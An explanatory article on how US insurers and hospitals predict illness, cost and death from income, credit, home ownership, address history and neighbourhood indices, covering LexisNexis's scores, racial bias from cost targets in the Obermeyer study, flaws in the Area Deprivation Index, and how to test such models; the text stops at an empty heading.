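# Predicting Disease Risk from Income, Credit and Residence Records, and Testing Whether It Is Fair

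## What it means to predict health from money and housing records

Insurers and hospitals in the United States estimate who will fall ill, run up large medical bills or die partly from nonmedical records, such as income, debts, evictions, home ownership and how often a person has changed address. Poor people go into hospital more often than rich people, and where a person lives often predicts serious illness better than income or education, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure* (2026). Companies gather these records on individuals, compute a *health score* (a number that ranks people by predicted illness, medical cost or use of care) and sell it to those who will treat the person, pay for their care or insure them.

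### The LexisNexis Socioeconomic Health Score

One such product is the Socioeconomic Health Score of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a data company. A health plan sends the company a list of its members and receives a score for each. Software matches each member to a profile in the company's files, which covered about 280 million identities in 2017 (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2017). It draws several hundred *attributes* (single facts or figures calculated from them) from the profile, and a statistical model combines these into the score. *EveryMove Validates LexisNexis Socioeconomic Health Score as a Predictor of Health Risk* (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2016) describes a client that supplied only names, sexes, birth dates and addresses. The client later reported that the tenth of members with the highest scores were sicker than average.

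LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Improved health risk modeling*, a case study for prospective buyers, lists inputs that include income and falls in income, bankruptcies, applications for high-interest loans, liens, evictions, felonies, education, accident reports and voter registration. The company's *LexisNexis Socioeconomic Health Attributes* lists current and previous addresses, assets, relatives and requests for sub-prime credit. The company gives a reason for most of these. It suggests that registered voters may also take an interest in their own health, and that evictions and liens are signs that health "may not be a priority". The second reason is weak, since a person can lose their home because they lost their job through illness. The case for address history is better, as *LexisNexis Socioeconomic Health Scores* cites research in which people without stable housing put off medicines and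 care.

The score comes in two forms, which LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Socioeconomic Health Scores* defines. One is an index:

index = the member's forecast ÷ the average forecast for the plan's members

One form of the score is an index, which divides a member's forecast cost by the average forecast. If the average is $6,000 and the member's is $9,000, the index is 1.5, and anything above 1 means above-average risk. The other form is a percentile from 1 to 100, where 100 marks the riskiest members. The main score predicts cost over the next 12 months. Other scores predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, whether they will take their medicines, and how motivated they are to look after themselves.

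Insurers wanted to predict health from money and housing records because of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 reform of American health insurance. They had usually forecast a member's costs from past claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send. The Act stopped them from turning away people with existing illnesses, and millions joined who had never had insurance and so had no claims to forecast from. Even people with years of cover can have few medical records. *Socioeconomics and morbidity*, a Milliman white paper by Whittal and Weaver (2018), put the share of commercially insured people who enter hospital in a given year at about 5%, whereas everyone has an address.

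### What ProPublica found in 2018

The business attracted little public scrutiny until ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, sent a reporter to a health insurance conference in San Diego. LexisNexis said at its booth there that it predicted medical costs using 442 non-medical attributes per person, drawn from more than 78 billion records. The company said that people who move to a smaller home tend to have higher medical costs, and that patients with more valuable homes are less likely to be readmitted to hospital. It said that it had checked its scores against claims and clinical data, but it would not share its methods. Eric McCulley, a director at the company, said that a high school dropout who had recently lost income and had no relative nearby might have higher than expected costs, but agreed when asked that the same person could be healthy.

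LexisNexis insisted that health plans used the scores only to get care to patients, never to set prices. It said three federal laws prohibited using them for pricing, but privacy experts told ProPublica that none of them did, and the company backed off. It then said that its contracts forbade the practice, but would not show one. Marcos Dachary, who worked in business development at Milliman, said of using the scores in pricing, "There could be an opportunity." He said an insurer could raise premiums or revise its contracts with doctors and hospitals, but that it was too early to tell whether the scores would work for this and that they could also be used to discriminate.

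ProPublica found a firm considering the idea, but no premium that anyone had set with it. Better evidence came later from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of state regulators. Its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 health insurers questioned by sixteen states, with answers due in January 2025. Of the 76 that sold policies to individuals, three were using, planning or exploring AI to bring social factors into their rates, and all three were still at the research stage. Forty-six were doing so for programmes that help people manage a disease. These are insurers' own answers, and the survey left out short-term health policies and simple scorecards, where one might expect to find cruder pricing based on social records. Within ordinary individual cover, though, LexisNexis's account of how insurers use the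 data looks broadly right.

### What LexisNexis sells now, and on what terms

LexisNexis Risk Solutions still offers the scores, for instance to agencies that look after veterans, in its *Social Determinants of Health*. It sells similar data under a newer name, *LexisNexis Social Drivers of Health Insights*, which covers nearly every adult in the country. Buyers can get this data with identities attached or replaced by tokens.

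The terms are much the same for both. A buyer may not use the data as a factor in deciding whether someone is eligible for credit, insurance or a job. This restriction comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on reports that lenders, insurers and employers use to judge individuals. LexisNexis maintains that its health data is not a "consumer report" under that Act, so it has to keep buyers from using it as one. The published terms do not explicitly mention price. The company also warns that its sources may contain errors and advises buyers to verify data independently before relying on it.

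The person being scored is badly placed to check the score. A ProPublica reporter asked LexisNexis for the file it held on them and received 182 pages, which included decades of phone numbers, home addresses going back to childhood and a field beside each address for marking it "high risk". The file contained no health scores. The company said that if any existed, it had calculated them for the reporter's insurer and could not release them.

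### Three uses for a score

LexisNexis designed its scores to direct help to patients. It launched its readmission score in *LexisNexis Assists Hospitals in Predicting Readmissions with Non-clinical Data* (2018) for hospitals deciding whom to watch after discharge. A patient who lives alone and has no car might get a visiting nurse or a lift to the next appointment. A high score therefore benefits the patient, and a mistakenly low one can deny a nurse to someone who needs one. A mistakenly high score wastes a phone call and intrudes on the patient's privacy. Erin Kaufman, a data analyst who left the insurer Aetna, told ProPublica how wrong it felt to work with a broker's file on members' hobbies, magazines and guns. These benefits depend on hospitals and insurers acting on the scores, which often may not happen. *Are health plans actually using their social determinants data?* (Becker's)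 reported a survey of 50 health plan leaders on maternal care, in which 60% of the plans screened members for social needs and 7% considered themselves very effective at acting on the answers.

In *paying or rating health plans*, a score affects how much money one organisation pays another. Governments and employers often pay a plan a fixed sum per member. A plan that attracts sicker people would lose money this way, so the payer raises the sum for members whose predicted cost is higher, which actuaries call risk adjustment. The 2020 study *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators* used the claims of 1.18 million privately insured adults and added social facts to the usual age, sex and diagnoses. These were *area-level measures*, values for a whole ZIP code that the study assigned to everyone living there. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people,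 has adjusted payments to some groups of doctors and hospitals in a similar way through ACO REACH, a programme covered by the managed-care journal AJMC. ACO REACH closes at the end of 2026 and will be succeeded by LEAD, as Healthcare Innovation's *CMS’ LEAD Model Seeks to Address ACO REACH’s Limitations* reports. Under payments of this kind, a high score brings the plan more money, and the member gains indirectly because the plan has less reason to avoid people like them.

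When insurers use a risk score for rating, which means setting premiums, a high score raises the price. If an insurer rates a small firm's staff on their own record, a firm with sicker staff pays more. HLTH (2026), a health-industry publisher, notes that small firms with sicker employees do well when everyone shares one pool, while firms with healthy employees may feel they could get a better price alone. In 2024 Verikai, a San Francisco company, was selling a risk score for employee groups that combined medical claims with hundreds of thousands of behavioural and social factors. Coverager's *Merit Medicine says AI underwriting model could cut stop-loss loss ratios* reports that Verikai is now inactive. Its rival Gradient AI describes its models as trained on medical, prescription and laboratory data. According to Coverager's figures on another rival, Merit Medicine, excluding or repricing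 the riskiest groups in one portfolio would have cut the insurer's claims from 83.6% of premiums to 55%. Those groups would have had to pay more or go without cover. Plans can also influence who joins without changing premiums, and Whittal and Weaver mention marketing campaigns as one way to do so.

The stakes for a single person are highest in *accepting or pricing individual applicants* for life insurance and similar cover. LexisNexis sells a separate score for this, which LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis Risk Classifier* describes as a number distilled from public records, driving history and credit. Insurers call such outside sources *external consumer data*, and a score that predicts death from credit records is a *credit-based mortality score*. The Risk Classifier uses the same technology as the health scores to link records to people. Unlike the health scores, it is sold as a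 consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which allows an insurer to use it in judging an applicant. Applicants with better predicted mortality are more likely to be approved, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Analysis shows decreasing mortality risks for Black, Hispanic life insurance applicants* explains, and a favourable score can also spare them a medical examination. An applicant with a high predicted risk gains nothing from the score, while the insurer avoids a loss and its other customers may pay a little less.

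### Terms for judging a score

A *socioeconomic proxy* is a fact about money, housing or neighbourhood that a model uses in place of a direct measure of health. For example, a model might use an eviction notice to predict kidney disease when there is no blood test on file. The notice does not cause the disease, but evicted people may have it more often.

The *target* is the outcome a model is trained to predict. LexisNexis chose its attributes by testing them against eight targets, including total cost, hospital stays and emergency visits. Cost and sickness are different targets, because a person who cannot afford a doctor may be ill but have low medical costs.

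*AUC* measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two members who later went into hospital had scores of 80 and 40, and three who did not had scores of 70, 30 and 20. Pairing each member who went into hospital with each member who did not gives six pairs. The member who went into hospital has the higher score in every pair except 40 and 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

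*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% go into hospital. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. For example, doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged but makes the predictions twice as high as they should be. A hospital filling 50 places on a home-visit scheme needs only the ranking, but an insurer that sets premiums from predicted risk needs the risks themselves to be accurate.

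A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

### Two women in equal health

Ann has owned the same house for fifteen years. Beth has rented six flats in that time and has unpaid debts on her credit file. Both are well, and each has a 5% chance of a hospital stay next year, but their money and housing records don't show whether they are ill. Suppose that of 1,000 people with records like Ann's, 50 have a chronic illness that raises the chance of a hospital stay to 45%, and that of 1,000 people with records like Beth's, 200 do. Then 70 people in Ann's group will go into hospital (45% of 50, plus 5% of 950), and 130 in Beth's. A perfectly calibrated model that uses only these records therefore gives Ann a 7% risk and Beth a 13% risk. These predictions match the rate in each group, but they overstate Ann's own risk by 2 percentage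 points and Beth's by 8.

A nurse using the score to choose whom to call would call Beth unnecessarily, while an insurer using it to set premiums would charge her nearly twice as much as Ann for the same risk.

The insurer could reply that without the records it would have charged both women for a 10% risk, the average of the two groups, and Ann would have paid towards the illnesses of people in Beth's group. Verikai defended its own scores in a similar way, arguing that a more personal assessment would benefit a 25-year-old woman whom insurers charge heavily for her age and sex alone. Every insurance class averages over people who differ, and finer classes do bring premiums closer to what each class costs. But in this example medical information would predict risk better, because an insurer that knew who was chronically ill would put both Ann and Beth at 5%, and the address and credit records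 would add nothing. Whether real records add anything to a medical file has to be measured, and the answer may differ between a new member with no claims and an applicant who has just given a blood sample.

Suppose that most people with records like Beth's are Black and most people with records like Ann's are white. Although the model has no field for race, healthy Black applicants will pay more on average than healthy white ones, because a larger share of them have the kind of record that the model marks up. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, told ProPublica that the companies should measure how their scores might discriminate against poor, sick and minority people. At that point, LexisNexis had not published any of its work on the scores in a peer-reviewed journal.

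## Choosing the outcome to predict and the records to predict it from

Databases don't directly record ill health or need for care, so developers must choose a recorded outcome for the model to predict, such as next year's medical bills, a diagnosis code, a hospital admission or a death. A poor choice can cause harm even when the model uses no financial or housing data, as happened in the best-documented case.

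### Cost as the target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to pick patients for a care-management programme. Such programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million people a year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

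The model predicted a patient's total medical cost in the following year from a year of insurance claims, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and bills. Race was not an input. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients for 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to costs from claims and to diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests from the hospital's own records. They could then test calibration in two ways, by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same costs and whether they were equally healthy.

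Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but Black patients were in worse health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia. These measurements strengthen the finding because a count of diagnoses depends heavily on who has seen a doctor.

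Both results hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty explains part of it, since poor patients may lack transport or be unable to leave a job or a child, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes explain another part. They did not measure how much each contributes. Because of this gap, even a perfect forecast of cost would, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

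The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients whom the hospital put forward automatically, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped white patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it wherever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the next pair was equally ill. The 46.5% share shows the size of the gap in health, but no model produced it.

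A separate experiment shows what a builder could gain by choosing a different target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, each with its own target and again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The table gives the results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of emergency and hospital costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
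|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Emergency and hospital cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked group, but that group then accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. The drop matters much less to a programme meant to help the sick than to one meant to save money. Doctors' judgement did little to close the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, but would have made up 29.2% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients with the worst predicted health.

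The model's maker repeated the analysis on its own 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The maker then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

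### What a cost target does to records of income

Later work suggests that the problem extends from the target to the inputs. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 study, found that socioeconomic status and access to insurance play a central part in racial gaps in health spending. If so, income records in a cost model may indicate who gets care more than who is ill.

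Suppose the poorer members of a health plan have three chronic conditions on average but miss so much care that the plan spends only $1,200 on each condition, or $3,600 a person. The richer members have two conditions on average, at $2,000 each, or $4,000 a person. Two people join with no claims history, one poor and one rich. A cost model without income gives them the same score. Adding income makes the cost forecast more accurate but puts the richer, healthier person first in the queue for a nurse.

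*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives conditions under which leaving out a record makes predictions more accurate. For example, a model might predict cost as a stand-in for illness. Leaving out income then gives more accurate predictions of illness if, among people with the same other inputs, income is related to cost and illness in opposite directions, or is unrelated to illness. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the omitted record. If the stand-in differs from the true outcome only by random error, the usual advice to add more data still holds.

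This rule is hard to use because a builder who could see Y would not need a stand-in. One way around this is to measure health well in a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the three targets from the Obermeyer data using 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, and could identify the least biased one.

### Diagnosis, admission and death

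A diagnosis, like a bill, depends on someone having looked for a disease, though a diagnosis seems closer to illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often abnormal blood tests had no matching medical record. It used data on 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a British research study that tested every participant's blood on joining, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. There was no diagnosis or treatment on record for 19% of those whose blood sugar was in the diabetic range, 32% of those with poor kidney function and 62% of those with anaemia. Five years later, 81% of the unrecorded diabetes cases had entered the records, but only 31% of the anaemia cases. A single abnormal test is not a diagnosis, and some of these values later returned to normal, so the percentages overstate how much disease doctors missed.

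Gaps in recorded diagnoses still make a model worse. When Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test, those trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer cases than those trained on blood results. Checking a model against later diagnoses does not reveal this problem, because the anaemia model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who were anaemic at the start.

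Missed diagnoses can hide more illness among the better-off than among the poor, as they did for anaemia. Recognition within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Seeing a doctor is free in Britain, so the pattern may differ in the United States. Anyone building a model has to check the direction of the error for each disease and each country.

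Hospital admission is harder to overlook than a mild illness, and it costs a great deal. But people also end up in hospital because earlier care failed. Washington, Lonergan and colleagues (2024), in *Association of household net worth with healthcare costs after radical cystectomy*, followed 141,903 insured Americans for 90 days after surgery to remove the bladder. Patients from households worth over $500,000 had 28% lower odds of an acute hospital stay than patients whose wealth was unknown, and 25% higher odds of a visit to a doctor's office. So a model trained on admissions will tend to rank poor patients higher than a model trained on office visits would, which suits a programme that tries to prevent admissions.

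Death is the most reliably recorded outcome, because a death certificate does not depend on whether the person could afford a doctor. It is the event that a life insurer pays for. But deaths do not fully measure health needs, because arthritis and depression can make years of life much worse without ending it. Deaths are also rare among working-age people, so training a model takes data on many people or over many years.

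### Income

Insurers seldom have members' payslips, and people often decline to state their income when asked. *Homeownership Matters* (Rahman and Steeb, 2024) analysed a 2020 telephone survey in which about a fifth of the 401,958 respondents had no income on record, whereas only about 1% had no answer on whether they owned or rented. Data companies therefore estimate income, usually from facts such as home value, occupation and neighbourhood, which makes their estimates partly a measure of neighbourhood.

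Even commercial files with hundreds of millions of people have gaps. The insurance database that Washington and colleagues used had an income band for only about 60% of their patients and an occupation for at most 27%, so they dropped the occupation field. The education field came from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The survey does not publish answers by name, so the field probably describes the schooling of a patient's neighbours rather than the patient's own.

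Even correct income figures can mislead, because annual income leaves out savings and debts. It also understates the financial resources of retired people, who are the most likely to be ill. Someone who loses a job through illness has a low income this year but may have had a high one last year, so the date of the figure matters as much as the amount.

### Credit files

A credit file lists a person's loans, credit cards, balances, late payments, credit applications and debts passed to collectors. It does not normally contain income or savings. Federal law allows most negative entries to stay on credit reports for up to seven years and bankruptcies for up to ten, so a file can show the effects of a divorce or an operation long after the person has recovered. An unpaid hospital bill in the file is also a sign of illness, so it is useful for predicting disease but hard to defend as a measure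 of financial behaviour.

A *thin file* has too few entries to reveal much about the person. Young adults, recent immigrants and people who pay in cash often have one. The builder can fill in a missing value with the average, estimate it from the person's neighbourhood, or treat "no record" as a separate category. In the data on bladder patients, those with no recorded net worth had higher odds of a hospital stay than those in any recorded band, including households worth under $25,000, so the average would be a poor guess. A separate category keeps this information, but it also raises a person's predicted risk for having no file. Another common problem is a bad match, which attaches one person's debts to someone else with a similar name or an old address.

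### Home ownership and wealth

Home ownership is easier to establish than income because counties keep deeds and property tax records. Washington and colleagues' database used these records from more than 98% of American counties, but it described people only as a "probable homeowner" or "probable renter". A deed may name a trust, a company or a parent, which makes the person who lives in the house look like a tenant.

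The database contained an estimate of each household's net worth (assets minus debts), based on public and private consumer data. A household was defined as everyone with the same surname at the same street address. A married couple who kept their own names therefore counted as two households, while an adult son who rented his parents' basement was assigned the same net worth as his parents.

Home ownership is also a proxy for other things, such as age and marriage. Rahman and Steeb found that the odds of owning a home were about 17 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 18 to 24, and ten times as high for married people as for those who had never married. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.) After adjustment for age, sex and race, renters had 89% higher odds of having had a stroke than owners, and 27% higher odds of diabetes. After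 further adjustment for education, marital status, employment and income, the differences shrank to 18% for stroke and 5% for diabetes, and the diabetes difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Better records of income and work, if a model's builder had them, could therefore provide most of the information about diabetes that ownership does. The survey also counted people living under "other arrangements", such as with relatives, as renters.

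### Length of residence

Length of residence is easy to misread because data companies rarely have a direct record of a move. They collect dated documents that link a name to an address, such as deeds, voter rolls and credit applications, and treat the gap between dates as the length of stay. LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells a category of attributes called "address stability".

This method misses some moves and records others that never happened. A tenant who moves without applying for credit or registering to vote can seem to have stayed at the old flat for years. Someone whose address appears as "Apt 3" in one source and "No. 3" in another can seem to have moved. A student may stay listed at a parent's address, and a woman who changes her name on marriage may lose her earlier history. The method also doesn't count time before the file's first entry, even if the person had already lived in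 the house for twenty years.

The builder must also decide which measure to take from the residence records. A couple who sold their home of thirty years last year and a tenant who has moved six times in six years can both have one year at their current address. The number of moves in the past five or ten years distinguishes them.

Age causes the largest distortion, because older people have had more time to live at one address. Take 1,000 people aged 25, of whom 5% will go into hospital next year, and 1,000 aged 70, of whom 20% will. Suppose that 100 of the young and 600 of the old have been at their address for ten years or more, and that length of stay has no effect on health at any age. Then 125 of the 700 long-stayers will go into hospital (18%), as will 125 of the other 1,300 (just under 10%). A model that left out age would therefore predict higher risk for long-stayers, and including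 age would remove this false association.

Length of residence also depends on whether people own or rent. Owners move less than tenants because selling and buying a home is expensive, and they are also richer and more often married. A model without ownership as an input will attribute the effects of these differences to length of residence. It is more useful to compare owners with other owners, and tenants with other tenants, of similar age.

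People move for different reasons. Young, healthy people move for work, while sick and widowed people move to be near a daughter or a hospital. A recent immigrant has a short address history in the United States even if their life elsewhere was settled. Eviction is the clearest sign of hardship, but a court filing may end with the tenant staying, and a tenant who leaves after only a threat of eviction never appears in court records. A long stay is also ambiguous, since the person may be an owner who has paid off the mortgage and known the same doctor for decades, or a tenant who cannot afford the deposit for anywhere better.

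| In the file | A secure life | A strained one | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at one address | Owner with no mortgage | Tenant or owner who cannot afford to leave | Deed, home value, unpaid property tax |
| Moved last year | New job or first house | Eviction, or a move to be near care | Deed, court filing, age |
| Six moves in six years | Student or soldier | Rents rising faster than pay | Age, occupation, credit applications |
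| No address history | Recent arrival with a good job | Homeless, or living in someone else's name | Often nothing in the file |

Most of the evidence on housing and health concerns how secure the housing is and the quality of the place, not how many years someone has lived there. Rahman and Steeb cite research linking residential stability to better health, but their own survey data cover owning and renting, not length of stay. Moving can also improve health. In Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that began in the 1990s, a lottery offered some families in public housing a voucher to move to a low-poverty area. Ten to fifteen years later, the women in those families had less diabetes and extreme obesity than women who had received no offer, so a score that treated moving as a sign of higher risk would have been wrong about them.

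Length of residence needs more checking than any other individual record. A model builder should at least include age and home ownership alongside it, count moves separately from years of residence, and let the predicted risk rise for both very short and very long stays if the data support it. If length of residence still improves the prediction among people of the same age and ownership status, it may be worth keeping.

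### Neighbourhood against individual records

When individual records are missing or doubtful, most model builders use the person's address instead. A neighbourhood index combines several census figures for an area, such as poverty, schooling and unemployment, into one score. The smallest areas in common use are block groups, with 600 to 3,000 people, and tracts, with 1,200 to 8,000.

The Census Bureau's finding that where people live often predicts illness better than their income or education comes from *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025). The researchers linked the health records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to death records and to the patients' own answers to the American Community Survey. They then compared eight neighbourhood indices with the patients' education, household poverty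 and occupation. After adjusting for age, sex, race and rurality, the indices were generally better at predicting high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, while education and poverty were better at predicting death. In its July 2026 account of the study, the Census Bureau therefore suggests using area measures to find communities with chronic disease and individual data to understand deaths.

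Two features of the data may exaggerate the advantage of the area measures. The study counted the three diseases only if a patient had a diagnosis code, a method with the faults that Jeong and colleagues describe, whereas its count of deaths did not depend on a doctor's visit. The survey answers also date from 2005 to 2022, and the diagnoses from 2019 to 2021. A household's poverty in 2006 is a weak guide to its poverty in 2020, while education seldom changes after the age of 25. Neither point overturns the result, but the area measures might have a smaller advantage for an insurer with up-to-date incomes.

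Neighbourhood measures that help predict illness across millions of people may still describe individuals poorly. In *Social Risk at Individual vs Neighborhood Levels and Health Care Use*, Knox, Tucher and colleagues (2025) asked 13,527 members of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, about trouble with money, food, housing and transport. In the most deprived quarter of neighbourhoods, 40.1% reported at least one such problem, compared with 33.8% elsewhere. More than half of those with a problem lived outside that quarter, so a programme that selected people by address alone would have missed them. The correlation between the area measures and the individual ones was only 0.11 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The gap between neighbourhoods would probably be wider among the general public, because Medicaid members are poor wherever they live.

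### The Area Deprivation Index and expensive cities

The choice of index can decide who gets help. The best-known American one is the Area Deprivation Index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes for every block group through a website called the Neighborhood Atlas. It combines 17 census figures, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (weight 1 × figure 1) + (weight 2 × figure 2) + … + (weight 17 × figure 17)

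The weights come from a 2003 paper by Gopal Singh, who first put all 17 figures on a common scale by taking each figure, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, showed that the Atlas leaves out this step, even though some figures are shares between 0 and 1 and others are in dollars. In his example, a median home value of $96,800 times its weight of −0.0688 contributes about −6,660 to the score, and a median income of $36,854 contributes about −3,600, while a poverty rate of 21% contributes 0.02. Home value and income together make up 98.8% of the total, and Petterson reproduced the Atlas rankings almost exactly from just those two figures.

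Poor areas in expensive cities therefore get low deprivation scores. Medicare gave extra advance payments to groups of doctors with more patients in areas at or above the index's 85th percentile. No block group in Washington, DC, reached that percentile, but 85 of the city's 532 did when Petterson put the figures on a common scale. The share of block groups that reached it rose from 1.5% to 16.0% in California and fell from 30% to 13.2% in Kansas, where houses are cheap. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* reports that Edward Hannan and colleagues found the same fault in New York State. Areas there with high poverty and unemployment had very low deprivation scores because their homes were expensive.

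Census home values are questionable in places with few homeowners because they cover only owner-occupied homes. In the tenth of block groups with the fewest owners, the average poverty rate was 21%, yet the typical home value was about $350,000, well above the national average. A few expensive homes can make a neighbourhood of poor tenants look wealthy.

The index's publisher, the Center for Health Disparities Research, calls it a validated measure in *About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)* and counts more than 2,500 peer-reviewed papers that have used it. Petterson counters that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation is associated with worse health, so these papers cannot show that this one is well made. Limburg and colleagues' results support both sides. The Atlas version was among the strongest predictors overall, but it failed to predict high blood pressure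 in small towns and rural areas, where a version on a common scale still worked.

Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, built a corrected index and tested it and the Neighborhood Atlas index against life expectancy. The two predicted about equally well in the roughly three-quarters of tracts where their scores were within 20 points of each other, and the corrected index did better in the rest. Gladish and colleagues were testing their own product, and they averaged the Atlas scores up to tracts, which the Atlas's publisher advises against. Their result is still what one would expect from the arithmetic, and it explains how a faulty index can pass so many tests, since the places where the index is wrong have little effect on a national average.

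Netznik (2026) noted in August that the Atlas version still did not put its figures on a common scale. A hospital in New York or San Francisco that uses this version to decide whom to call could rank a poor tenant among the least deprived people in the country. Mapping the index against the local poverty rate first would reveal the problem.

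## Measuring how well the records predict illness and death

Records of debt, income and housing are nearly always related to health, so finding a relationship is weak evidence that they are useful for prediction. The important measure is how much predictions improve when these records are added to the information an insurer or hospital already has, which normally includes age and sex, and often a medical file.

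### How to run the test

To test a model, its builder first sets aside some people whose records are not used in training. A model with hundreds of inputs can pick up coincidences, such as a run of illness among people who moved in one particular month, that make it more accurate on the people it learned from than on anyone new. Members of the same household should not be split between the two groups. They share an address and often their debts, so a wife's records in the test group would partly repeat her husband's in the training group. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* by keeping each household in one group. Testing on a later period is harder, because prices, laws and record-keeping change. Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in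 Predicting Risk of Outcomes in Studies*, training a model on a hospital system's patients from 2009 and testing it on patients from 2012.

The builder then reports how well the model ranks the people it has not seen, usually as an AUC, and how well it is calibrated. To check calibration, one sorts these people into bands of predicted risk and compares the predicted number of deaths in each band with the actual number. Studies of life insurance scores tend to skip the AUC and compare each band with a standard mortality table:

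relative mortality = deaths in the band ÷ deaths the table predicts for people of the same ages and sexes

If a band has 90 deaths and the table predicts 60, its relative mortality is 150%. Companies usually advertise the ratio of the worst band's relative mortality to the best band's.

Many studies leave out the most important comparison, which is between a model that uses age, sex and medical data and one that uses the same inputs plus the money and housing records, both tested on the same people. The improvement from adding the records can be very different from how well they predict alone. Take the groups of Ann and Beth, the two healthy women with unlike records. Of the 2,000 people in the two groups, 200 go into hospital, and 130 of those have records like Beth's. For a yes-or-no record, the AUC is the average of the share of people with the outcome whom the record flags (130 of 200,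 or 65%) and the share of people without it whom the record does not flag (930 of 1,800, or 52%). The records alone therefore have an AUC of 0.58, which is better than guessing. Chronic illness alone gives 0.74. Using both also gives 0.74, because the records make no difference to the risk among the chronically ill or among the well.

### The Aviva trial

The first well-known trial of consumer data in life insurance tested whether a model could match the decisions of underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price. It did not measure deaths. In 2010 the American arm of Aviva, a British insurer, tested marketing data on 60,000 recent applicants, as Scism and Maremont (2010) reported in *Insurers Test Data Profiles to Identify Risky Clients*. Deloitte Consulting built a model on half of them, using application forms, driving records, past insurance applications and a marketing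 file of likely hobbies, television habits and estimated income, but no blood or urine tests. Deloitte then ran the model on the other half and compared its decisions with those of Aviva's underwriters, who had the test results. Aviva called the result persuasive. Deloitte attributed about 37% of the model's predictive ability to the marketing data.

In the Deloitte paper *Predictive Modeling for Life Insurance*, Batty, Tripathi and colleagues (2010) explain why insurers might build a model to copy underwriters' decisions instead of predicting deaths. A life insurer can typically expect fewer than one death in the first year for every 1,000 new policies. The policies run for ten or twenty years, and few companies had kept usable records for that long. An application, however, produces a decision within months. Batty and colleagues argue that individual underwriters' inconsistencies largely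 cancel out, much as the average of 787 guesses at a county fair came within a pound of an ox's true weight. But errors that underwriters share don't cancel out, so if a company's underwriters all misjudge the same kind of applicant in the same way, the model will too.

The 37% describes how the predictive contribution was divided among the inputs to one model, not how much predictive value the marketing data added. If Deloitte had left that data out, the application forms might have provided much of the same predictive information.

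### TrueRisk Life

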